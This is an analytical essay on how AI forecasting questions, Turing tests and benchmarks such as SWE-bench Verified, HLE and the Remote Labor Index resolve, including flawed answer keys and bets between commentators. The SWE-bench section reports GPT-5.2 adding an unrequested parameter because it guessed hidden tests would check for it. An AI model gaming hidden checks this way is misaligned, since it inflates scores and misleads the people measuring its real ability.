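In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported the strongest Turing test result up to then. Their study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing*, nearly 500 people took part, some of them undergraduates at the university and the others recruited online. Each chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI model on a split screen, then said which was the person.

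Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate for the real people it was compared with. Both models had instructions to adopt a specific human character and style. Without them, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, and the older GPT-4o got 21%.

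Whether GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test depends on which version one uses. In the discussion under *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one commenter said that AI should have to pass under the stricter conditions of a Metaculus question. Another replied that Alan Turing had specified an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning in 1950. Turing predicted that this interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly. Judges were right only 27% of the time when GPT-4.5 used a persona, and 64% of the time when it did not, so it met Turing's standard either way. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, narrowly missed that standard because judges identified it 77% of the time, which suggests that the standard is a poor proxy for general intelligence.

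For the weakly general AI question, the judges' expertise matters more than the high score. If each judge in a four-judge final had a 73% chance of choosing GPT-4.5, it would fool at least two of them about 94% of the time. But Metaculus requires reasonably well-informed judges, and the study's undergraduates and paid online participants may not qualify. Experts would probably catch the model more often. The study's judges also had only five minutes, a fifth of the time that judges had in 2018. The university reports that models could also pass in a separate replication by Jones and Bergen with 15-minute conversations, which weakens the objection about time but not the one about expertise.

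One participant in the forum discussion tried the researchers' public version of the test and identified the AI with two questions. When asked how many words were in the sentence "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?", the AI answered eight and stuck to that answer when challenged. The human correctly answered nine and seemed annoyed at being doubted. This is one anecdote about an unidentified model, but it illustrates how an informed judge can identify an AI.

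The test may even be harder for a more capable model. Steve Worswick, who built the chatbot that won bronze in 2018, pointed out that giving the exact population of Norway makes a program look less human. Bergen also says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". A judge can identify a model that refuses dangerous requests by asking it how to make a chemical weapon and recognising the refusal. For a model to pass, its developer has to build or instruct a version that pretends to know less and behaves less cautiously than the product the developer sells.

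### Pronouns, and a contest that stopped

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentences because working out what the pronoun refers to seemed to require common sense about objects and people. The test would also be easier to mark than a Turing test.

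*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly AI systems improved on this test. At a contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%. Metaculus opened its question after that, which is probably why it asked for a "robust version" of the test and gave the newer WinoGrande set as an example.

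Several of the test's developers helped write the 2022 history, which concludes that solving the schemas is no surrogate for common-sense reasoning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of puzzle without solving the problem of understanding. Harder puzzles don't fully address that objection. It is also hard to tell which sets of puzzles are robust. A good schema should not be solvable just by checking which words often appear together, but Kocijan and colleagues point out that whether a schema passes depends on which texts one checks.

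In a separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI*, Anthony (2018) asked for the top score at the next Winograd Schema contest. The median forecast was 88.7%, and the question resolved as ambiguous on the last day of 2020, probably because there was no contest to score. Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promoted the contest, said in 2019 that the sponsor had withdrawn and the $25,000 prize was no longer on offer.

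The forecasters may have been nearly right about the technology. Their forecast of 88.7% is close to the 90.1% that researchers published in November 2019, while the question was open. But the two numbers are not strictly comparable, because researchers could study the public schemas in advance. Ernest Davis, one of the test's developers, had written 60 new schemas for a contest and kept them unpublished. Using the public score to resolve the question would have meant accepting a result on schemas researchers had already seen in place of a result on new ones.

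### A limit on training data disappears

For years, the Metaculus criterion for SAT mathematics had two conditions. An AI system had to outscore three quarters of the students taking the exam, and its training data had to include fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems were acceptable if they were arguably distinct from SAT exams. Few people would now doubt that AI can meet the first condition, since systems that score full marks at the olympiad can surely do so.

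The limit on SAT exams in the training data was meant to stop a system from simply remembering the answers. But companies train large models on enormous amounts of internet text, which probably includes many old SAT exams, and they rarely publish what they used. Critics made this point in 2024, when they were still quoting the limit. A company would have had to filter its training data or train a special model to satisfy one clause of a forecasting question.

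By February 2026 the limit was gone from the text. The most obvious reason is that hardly any leading model could have met it, and outsiders could not have checked whether one did. Removing it made the criterion usable but left it with no protection against memorised answers. New exam problems would have given some protection, but the criterion still specifies exams from about 2015 to 2020.

The change also altered the question that earlier forecasters had answered. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 expected AI to master the exam by 2024 but thought no company would accept the data limit before 2030. Her late date, reasonable under the old text, could earn a bad score under the new one even if she was right about both the technology and the companies. Metaculus is reluctant to clarify open questions for this reason, but leaving the limit in place would have made the question depend on something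 no developer wanted to do.

### The Atari game and the unified system

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 game in which the player explores an underground temple, avoiding traps and collecting keys. It is hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Metaculus allows a system only the screen images and the standard controls. Some forecasters thought that without this test, the question would have described something far from AGI, since the other three tests mostly measure what a system already knows.

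The criterion limits the hours of play but doesn't clearly limit earlier training. A developer could train a system on many similar games and then give it under 100 hours with this one. A modern model's training data may also include complete guides to the game. The criterion doesn't specify whether that is allowed. It could count as cheating, or as ordinary preparation, since people read guides too.

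By early 2026, the Atari game was apparently the main obstacle. Blockchain News reports a February post in which Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that it was the only test left. His count is too generous because he credits different tests to different models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas Metaculus requires one system to pass all four. He also treats the Turing test as passed, which is doubtful under the administrators' interpretation.

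The requirement for a "unified" system is disputed. Metaculus explains that the system should be able to do things like discuss its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while playing Montezuma's Revenge, which is meant to exclude four separate programs joined together. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a company could train one large model specifically for the four tasks. That model would have no separable part for playing the game, and it might be no better at anything else. A defender answered that a single system passing such different tests would imply a more general ability. The critic's reading fits the text better, because nothing in it forbids training for the tests. But the defender also pointed out that nobody had bothered to train such a model, although it seemed feasible.

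### The stricter question

Metaculus also has a harder question, which leaves out the word "weakly". Its text, as Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded it in March 2026, again requires one system to meet four conditions:

- It must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and expose the machine.
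- With suitable robotic equipment and written instructions, it must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or the equivalent.
- It must average at least 90% on a large set of multiple-choice questions from many fields of expertise.
- It must solve programming problems, with only its first answer counting.

This text fixes some weaknesses of the older one. It describes the Turing test directly instead of using a prize's rules, so nobody has to work out which year's contest counts. It also gives Metaculus' administrators explicit authority to decide whether a test is well designed. However, it requires a system to pass "reliably" but accepts a single demonstration. A demonstration with few judges could succeed by luck, as the arithmetic for the Loebner final showed.

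People criticise the stricter question as both too strict and too loose. Robotics has lagged behind other AI, so a system that could do most office work might still fail to build the car. But the tasks are all fairly short, and none requires a system to manage a project for months or produce an original scientific idea, so an AI could meet every condition and still be unable to replace most professionals. The price on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* implied a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. This is weak evidence, because only seven people had traded.

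In 2022 the Metaculus community expected this system in mid-2057. In 2023 its estimate was October 2031, and by June 2026 it was November 2032, about a year later despite three years of rapid progress in AI. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about robots, or about anyone organising the tests. It is equally plausible that newcomers joined with later estimates. The median alone can't show which explanation is right, so it is a poor guide to how forecasters view AI in general.

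Some question writers responded by asking only about the part they cared about. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) requires at least two hours of conversation, with experts in AI as both the judges and the human participants. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of those participants. With five human participants, for example, the AI would pass if half the judges picked the same human as the most likely impostor. This is much more exact than a reference to the Loebner Prize, but organising the test would take a lot of expert time. In October 2025 the Metaculus community expected an AI to pass in May 2029. It also put an 85% chance on AI passing the Turing test in the bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor before 2030.

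### When AI forecasts better than people

Metaculus annulled another long-running question, which asked when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts. The median prediction among its 185 forecasters was August 2032. The resolution gives no explanation beyond the word "Annulled", which points to a flaw in the question.

The headline is ambiguous. "Humans" could mean the average member, the best members or the combined community forecast, which usually beats most individuals. "Better" could refer to one tournament or to all questions over several years. People also use AI when they forecast, so purely human forecasts become harder to find for comparison.

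A narrower question on the same subject shows how much such choices matter. In June 2026, the community gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030. The annulled question's median suggests that its forecasters thought superiority by 2030 was less likely than not. Some of the difference may be because people could no longer update their forecasts on the annulled question. But winning one tournament is also much easier than being better in general, and a tournament produces a published result that a resolver can use.

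### Which question did forecasters answer?

The Decoder presented the weakly general AI question as a forecast of "human-like AI", although its article also described some of the criteria. Others went further and treated a Metaculus median as the date when systems would be better than humans at every relevant task. A person could meet criteria such as scoring 600 on SAT mathematics and finishing an Atari game without being able to do most jobs.

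Defenders blame the readers, arguing that regular Metaculus members are used to forecasting the resolution criteria rather than the headline, so a reader who wants to know about another kind of AGI has to adjust for the difference. Critics doubt that most forecasters read the criteria so closely, especially on a question that attracts many people who are interested in AI but not in the details of how a question resolves.

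The dates partly support the critics. In May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize* noted that the community gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the criteria by July 2024, and found it hard to imagine how that could happen. The Turing test alone would have required an unusually humanlike system and someone to organise expert judges within 14 months. July 2024 passed without a resolution, but this proves little, because events given a 25% chance should fail to happen three times in four. The median forecast of January 2026 is stronger evidence. AI was by then at least as capable as most people had expected in 2023, so forecasters who paid attention to the question's text had probably underestimated how hard it would be for one system to pass all four tests, and those who answered the headline had no reason to consider that difficulty.

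### Tests that nobody has a reason to run

Metaculus relies on others to run these tests and publish the results, but a developer gains little by doing so. A company that sells AI for programming or research has no commercial reason to prove that its model can play a game from 1984, and it could attract criticism for hiding a model's nature from expert judges for two hours. One critic predicted that a company might train a system for the tests just to announce that it had built "AGI". That would give the company a motive, but it would also make the result worth less.

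Requiring one system to pass several tests makes the problem worse. Suppose AI is good enough to pass all four tests, and each test has an 80% chance of a proper, published trial on the same system before some date. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four trials take place is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A single team running all four would improve the odds, but researchers usually test whichever model suits their own study and then move on to a newer one. Jones and Bergen, for example, had no reason to teach GPT-4.5 to play Montezuma's Revenge when they gave it a Turing test.

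People may lose interest in running a question's remaining test as it comes to look simpler. In 2021 Metaculus opened a question on when AI could learn Montezuma's Revenge in under half an hour. It was still open in November 2025, with an estimated date of April 2026. Researchers once considered the game an important challenge, and a success would have earned them attention. Now that AI systems prove new theorems, a success would interest few people, though one is still required to resolve the question.

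Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* tried to avoid this dependence by letting industry experts decide in retrospect whether a system had met the standard, so nobody would have to stage a formal test. The market stood at 29% at one point. In the comments, one trader bet on No because of the Atari game and unified system requirements, so Metaculus' text still influenced the price. Another rejected the resolution method, arguing that industry experts are biased. Expert opinions would have been available by the deadline, unlike the missing test results, but the market didn't specify which experts would count or how many had to agree.

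## Benchmarks that change while a question is open

Few people have a reason to run the tests in Metaculus' questions about general AI. Benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, rarely have this problem, because AI companies publish scores on them to advertise new models. A question writer can pick a benchmark, a score and a date, and expect a published score to be available when the question closes. But a question may stay open for years, and a score of 80% may not mean the same thing when it closes as it did when it opened.

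### Scores that rise faster than expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, including MATH, the group's collection of competition mathematics problems. The best AI system at the time solved 6.9% of them. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and a little over 50% in 2025. The actual score on June 30, 2022 was 50.3%, from a result Google published that day, apparently by coincidence. A deadline one day earlier would have produced a much lower answer.

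The forecasters do not seem to have been careless. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%. A question written in 2021 asking whether AI would reach 50% by mid-2025 would have been settled in ten months, three years before its deadline.

In the same contest, however, forecasters overestimated how quickly AI would improve at recognising images altered to fool it. A year later, the new MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, close to the middle, according to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

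Newer tests have aged about as fast. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very hard, expert-written questions on many subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 8% in *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects such as game development and architecture. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

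Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, dropped the science benchmark GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because the benchmark was saturated. Luck matters more once scores bunch near a threshold. A model that gets 93% of a certain kind of question right in the long run will usually score between about 89% and 97% on a new test of 200 such questions, so it could easily land on either side of a 95% threshold.

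### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose that the answer key for LedgerBench, the fictional bookkeeping test, is wrong for 25 of its 500 sets of accounts, or 5%. A system's score is then

score = 0.95 × a + 0.05 × m

where a is the share of sound items it gets right and m is the share of faulty items on which its answer matches the wrong key. A system that is always right has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 95%.

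Suppose a forecasting question requires a score of 96%. The perfect bookkeeper would fall short unless it gave the same wrong answer as the key on at least five faulty items. A worse system could pass if the key had leaked into its training data. If it got only 97% of the sound items right but reproduced 90% of the key's wrong answers, it would score 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 96.7%, and the question would resolve Yes.

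A threshold below the ceiling still works, but it is stricter than it looks. With the same key, an honest system must get 94.7% of the sound items right to score 90%.

Forecasters do not always check a benchmark's maximum score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people that included a question about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems. The estimated maximum average score was 1.82, and some people forecast a higher one.

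### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. An AI gets a description of a fault and has to fix it, and automated tests check the fix. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after software engineers removed faulty tasks from an older version. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connects the work to a risk level in the company's safety policy.

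In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that could be passed by only one way of writing the fix. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

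Of the audited tasks, 82 were flawed, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If none of those 82 could be passed, a programmer who solved every other task would score 83.6%. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the best actual score was 80.9%. The median forecast may therefore have been higher than any system could score without cheating.

Epoch AI doubted that flawed tasks had held scores down to about 80%. It cited estimates that only 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, and in its own runs at least one model had solved 87% of all the tasks. OpenAI's audit is more thorough, but some tasks it called flawed can still be solved. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

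In one of those successes, GPT-5.2 passed a test that no one working honestly from the task description would pass. The test required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced such a parameter, and it added one in case the hidden tests checked for it. Leaked information is most useful on faulty items like this, as in the LedgerBench example.

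OpenAI then looked for leaks more widely. It used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. This is strong evidence that the models' training data included some of the answers. It doesn't show how much of a typical score came from memory, so OpenAI's conclusion that further gains no longer reflect real improvement is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports.

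Someone resolving an open question about SWE-bench Verified can still find scores on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, though the page labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, and in February 2026 it significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on the tasks. A score from March 2026 is therefore hard to compare with one from January, even on the same page.

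Keeping the questions secret reduces leakage. Only 10 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects are public. But secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the answer key, so a private benchmark might have as many errors as SWE-bench Verified without anyone finding them.

### A new test under an old name

Benchmark makers often respond to errors and saturation by revising the test. HLE had 3,000 questions in January 2025 and 2,500 in a later version of the paper by Phan and colleagues. HLE's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its index, where Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%.

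A question might ask whether any AI will reach 70% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) by the end of 2026. Anthropic's 74.2% on the original exam settles it as Yes. But if the question names Artificial Analysis as its source, the resolver has to decide whether HLE-Diamond is a functional equivalent of HLE, and the leading score in October was two points short of 70%.

The mix of questions can also decide such a case. Half of HLE-Diamond tests reasoning and half tests knowledge, and Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions. If 70% of the questions had tested reasoning, the same model would have scored 0.7 × 78 + 0.3 × 58, or 72%.

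Artificial Analysis also made a harder version of CritPt by removing 30 of its 70 research-level physics problems, the ones that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it can also solve the 30 easier problems every time, its score on the full set would be (0.72 × 40 + 30)/70, or 84%. A question with a threshold of 80% would then resolve No on the harder version and Yes on the full set.

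Some benchmarks change without getting a new name. OSWorld tests whether AI can do simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. According to Epoch AI, a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, OSWorld's maintainers have since edited 10% of the instructions, and another 10% of tasks depend on live web pages. The survey's organisers had asked people to forecast the score for the end of 2025. Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3% and later updated it to 72.6%, so a question with a 70% threshold would have changed from No to Yes after it had apparently been settled.

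### Tools, effort and who runs the test

The 74.2% and 68% scores on the two versions of HLE also came from different test conditions. Anthropic allowed its model to use tools, while Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page specifies no tools and one attempt per question. Another AI model then checks whether the answer matches the key. Scale AI warns that the choice of this judge and its instructions can make a small difference on borderline answers.

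Developers also let users choose how long a model thinks. On Artificial Analysis' overall index, Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs about ten times as much. If a question about Opus 5.5's score doesn't specify the setting, either number could be the correct answer.

Many of these choices can change at once, as they did in the Remote Labor Index. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. A second agent inspected its work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. The testers allowed $150 of computing per project, compared with $50 for other models, because Fable 5 cost more to run. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Counting the remaining 22 as failures would lower the score to 14.6%, so the answer to a question with a 15%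 threshold would depend on how those projects were counted.

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% probably comes from better set-ups and bigger budgets. Whether that should count depends on the question's purpose. An employer deciding whether to hire a freelancer cares what the best available system can do, including the second agent. A researcher comparing the models themselves would want the same set-up for each.

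Who runs the test can matter as much as the settings. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, while Epoch AI got at most 18.7%. The survey gave forecasters OpenAI's figure as a starting point but used Epoch AI's tests to resolve the question. On a Manifold market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, traders argued over whether to count a 32% score that OpenAI had reported. One thought companies had too strong an incentive to make their models look good, while another saw no reason to think OpenAI had made the number up.

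### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

"Can do X" might mean that a model usually succeeds, that it has succeeded at least once, or that it never fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured all three. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times.

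The top five models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 attempts had to succeed. The table applies a 95% threshold to two of the 18 models in the study.

| What "can answer these questions" means | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 97.8%: Yes | 91.2%: No |
| Right at least once in 16 attempts at a family | 100%: Yes | 99.3%: Yes |
| Right on all 16 attempts at a family | 92.4%: No | 63.0%: No |

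Opus 5.5 trails by under seven points on a single attempt and by 29 points when all 16 attempts must be correct, because small error rates add up. Some of its failures are refusals to answer, and counting those as correct would raise its lowest score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

A model can lose points on the strictest reading by consistently failing the same questions rather than by behaving erratically. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread at random, its chance of 16 straight successes would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, well below the actual 92.4%. It gets 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four. It apparently fails about a dozen questions nearly every time and is very reliable on the rest. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from inconsistency.

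These figures are also a weak guide to everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual people also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, and they were not tested on 16 repeated tries.

The right reading depends on why someone is asking. A firm that wants an AI to handle its accounts needs it to succeed nearly every time, while someone trying to break into a computer system may need only one success, as long as they can tell which attempt worked. Companies usually publish single-try scores, which don't directly measure either consistency across attempts or the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

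### The bettor who picked the wrong leaderboard

In July 2025 a trader on Manifold looked for benchmarks on which other people underestimated AI progress. The trader reasoned that if AI models already scored above 10% on a supposedly hard test, developers would soon push the score far higher, while most people would still expect that to take years. The obvious candidate was ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples, and the trader bet that scores on it would rise quickly.

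The price didn't move when Grok 4, a new model from xAI, did well on the test's public leaderboard. This made the trader suspicious, and on reading the details the trader found that only entries eligible for the ARC prize counted. Contestants had to submit their systems through the competition site Kaggle, without access to internet services and with only about $50 of computing per submission. To receive a prize, they also had to open-source their work.

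A company like xAI keeps its best model private and runs it on its own servers, where customers reach it over the internet. Grok 4 therefore could not count, and neither could any similar model that beat it. The trader sold the position, called the episode "kind of embarrassing", and could not find a market that used the public leaderboard.

As with the mathematics prizes, the rules excluded the models most people had in mind. The prize measures how well people can solve the puzzles with cheap and open software, which is a sensible thing to measure. But the trader could have been right about how fast benchmarks saturate and still lost money on this market.

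### Why people keep using benchmarks

Despite all this, benchmark questions usually get an answer with little effort. A resolver can look up a score well within Metaculus' fifteen-minute limit, and a program grades most tests.

Measuring something closer to real work is much more expensive. On the Remote Labor Index, trained people open the files for each project and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. Mazeika and colleagues found that these evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. Replacing them with AI judges would save money, but 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried this, the judges overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold.

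Public benchmark results are also harder to dispute than the alternatives, because anyone can look up the score and outsiders can check the test questions for mistakes. In the 2025 survey, all five forecasting questions about benchmarks resolved to a number, and the median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact. Another question, about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, went unresolved because the company removed the category from its policy.

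A benchmark question can settle cleanly and still leave people uncertain about what they wanted to know. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

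## Bets and predictions settled by the people who made them

The resolver of a benchmark question usually has to accept the published score, even if it is misleading. Two people who bet privately can settle the bet by what they both meant, and they can agree to fix a bad clause, because no large group of other people has relied on the wording. But the person who decides the outcome may have money or a reputation at stake.

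### Scott Alexander's five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet $100 with a reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, who goes by Vitor, that AI would get better at compositionality, which means combining the parts of a scene as a prompt describes. Image generators of the time often drew the right parts but combined them incorrectly. For example, if the prompt described an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, they might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to solve most of these problems, while Vitor thought a true solution would be about as hard as building general AI.

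Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet with Vitor. On June 1, 2025, Alexander could pick the best available image generator, which would make ten images for each of five prompts. One prompt described a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, and another described a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

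Allowing ten tries per prompt made this standard much easier to meet than it sounds. A generator that gets each image right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success in ten tries. Its chance of succeeding on three or more of the five prompts, which would win Alexander the bet, is about 77%.

Scott Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, judging that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots. One prompt called for a farmer in a cathedral, and Alexander accepted a robot in a little hat, reasoning that the change to robots had made the prompt harder. He had been stricter with OpenAI's older DALL-E 2, refusing to count a farmer who stood in front of the cathedral.

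Readers objected to Alexander's claim. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked ten of its workers to judge the images. Surge AI reports that nine accepted the best cat picture, but they split evenly on whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 245* and added it to his public list of mistakes.

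Chen was now the judge in practice, although the terms named Gwern. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) made the outcome depend on whether Chen was satisfied. The community forecast was 90%, but the question resolved No. In January 2024 Surge AI found that DALL-E 3 passed two prompts and came close on the astronaut and fox. In one image the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float beside the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but people who hadn't seen the prompt described a tongue or a cherry where the lipstick should have been. If Chen had accepted either image, the question would have resolved Yes.

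By December 2024, a reader had tried Google's Imagen 3 and reported four successes in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Alexander later counted only three in images from the same model, which would still have been enough to win. But he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline. On June 1, 2025, OpenAI's 4o got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball in the cathedral red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

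Vitor conceded but, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, complained that Alexander had shifted the terms to suit the models' limitations, claimed victory, retracted the claim and later claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander accepted this and apologised. The shift in terms was presumably substituting robots for people, which Alexander had said in his victory post that both men agreed on. By 2025 this no longer affected the result, because 4o could draw people.

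The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, accepted the result but not Alexander's conclusion that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* also describes new scenes that 4o got wrong, including a row of five figures with a three-headed bear. Alexander replied that 4o did as well on new prompts of about the same difficulty, and that his own post had shown it failing a harder one. Both claims can be true, since Marcus's scenes were more complicated than the ones in the bet. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested a better design, in which Gwern or somebody else would also write comparable new prompts for the AI to pass.

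### Bryan Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that AI would not be able to do well on Caplan's exams by 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, he must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by January 30, 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades its answers as he would a student's. If it earns an A or A− on at least five, Barnett wins $500. Otherwise Caplan keeps the $500 that Barnett paid in advance.

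Caplan is therefore both a bettor and the person who decides the grades. If Barnett suspects unfairness, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok or to another economist whom both men accept. But the arbiter cannot raise a grade, only exclude the exam and replace it with an older one, which Caplan would presumably grade too. If the arbiter excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back, so persistently unfair grading could leave him with a refund when he should have won.

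Caplan soon graded against his own interest. About two months into the bet, a reader gave the same midterm to the newly released GPT-4. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan awarded it 73 points out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. He wondered whether the model's training data had included his earlier post about the exam. He then tried an exam from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reported in April 2023 that GPT-4 got the highest score. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett also gave it an A on the first exam, but he was not yet sure it could win the bet.

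Caplan admitted that his reasoning from past technologies had failed him. He still did not concede, because he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning through luck. That would fit an AI with about a 90% chance of an A on each exam. If the exams were independent, its chance of at least five As would be

6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 + 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.89

which leaves Caplan 11%. His refusal is within the terms, since an A on two exams does not satisfy a test of six, and he can wait until January 2029 to run it. Barnett had already won most of the argument about exams in 2023. Whether exams were a good proxy is less clear, because Caplan's original complaint was that new technologies promise too much, and one reader objected from the start that passing exams is not economically useful.

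### Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's ten tasks

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a larger bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.

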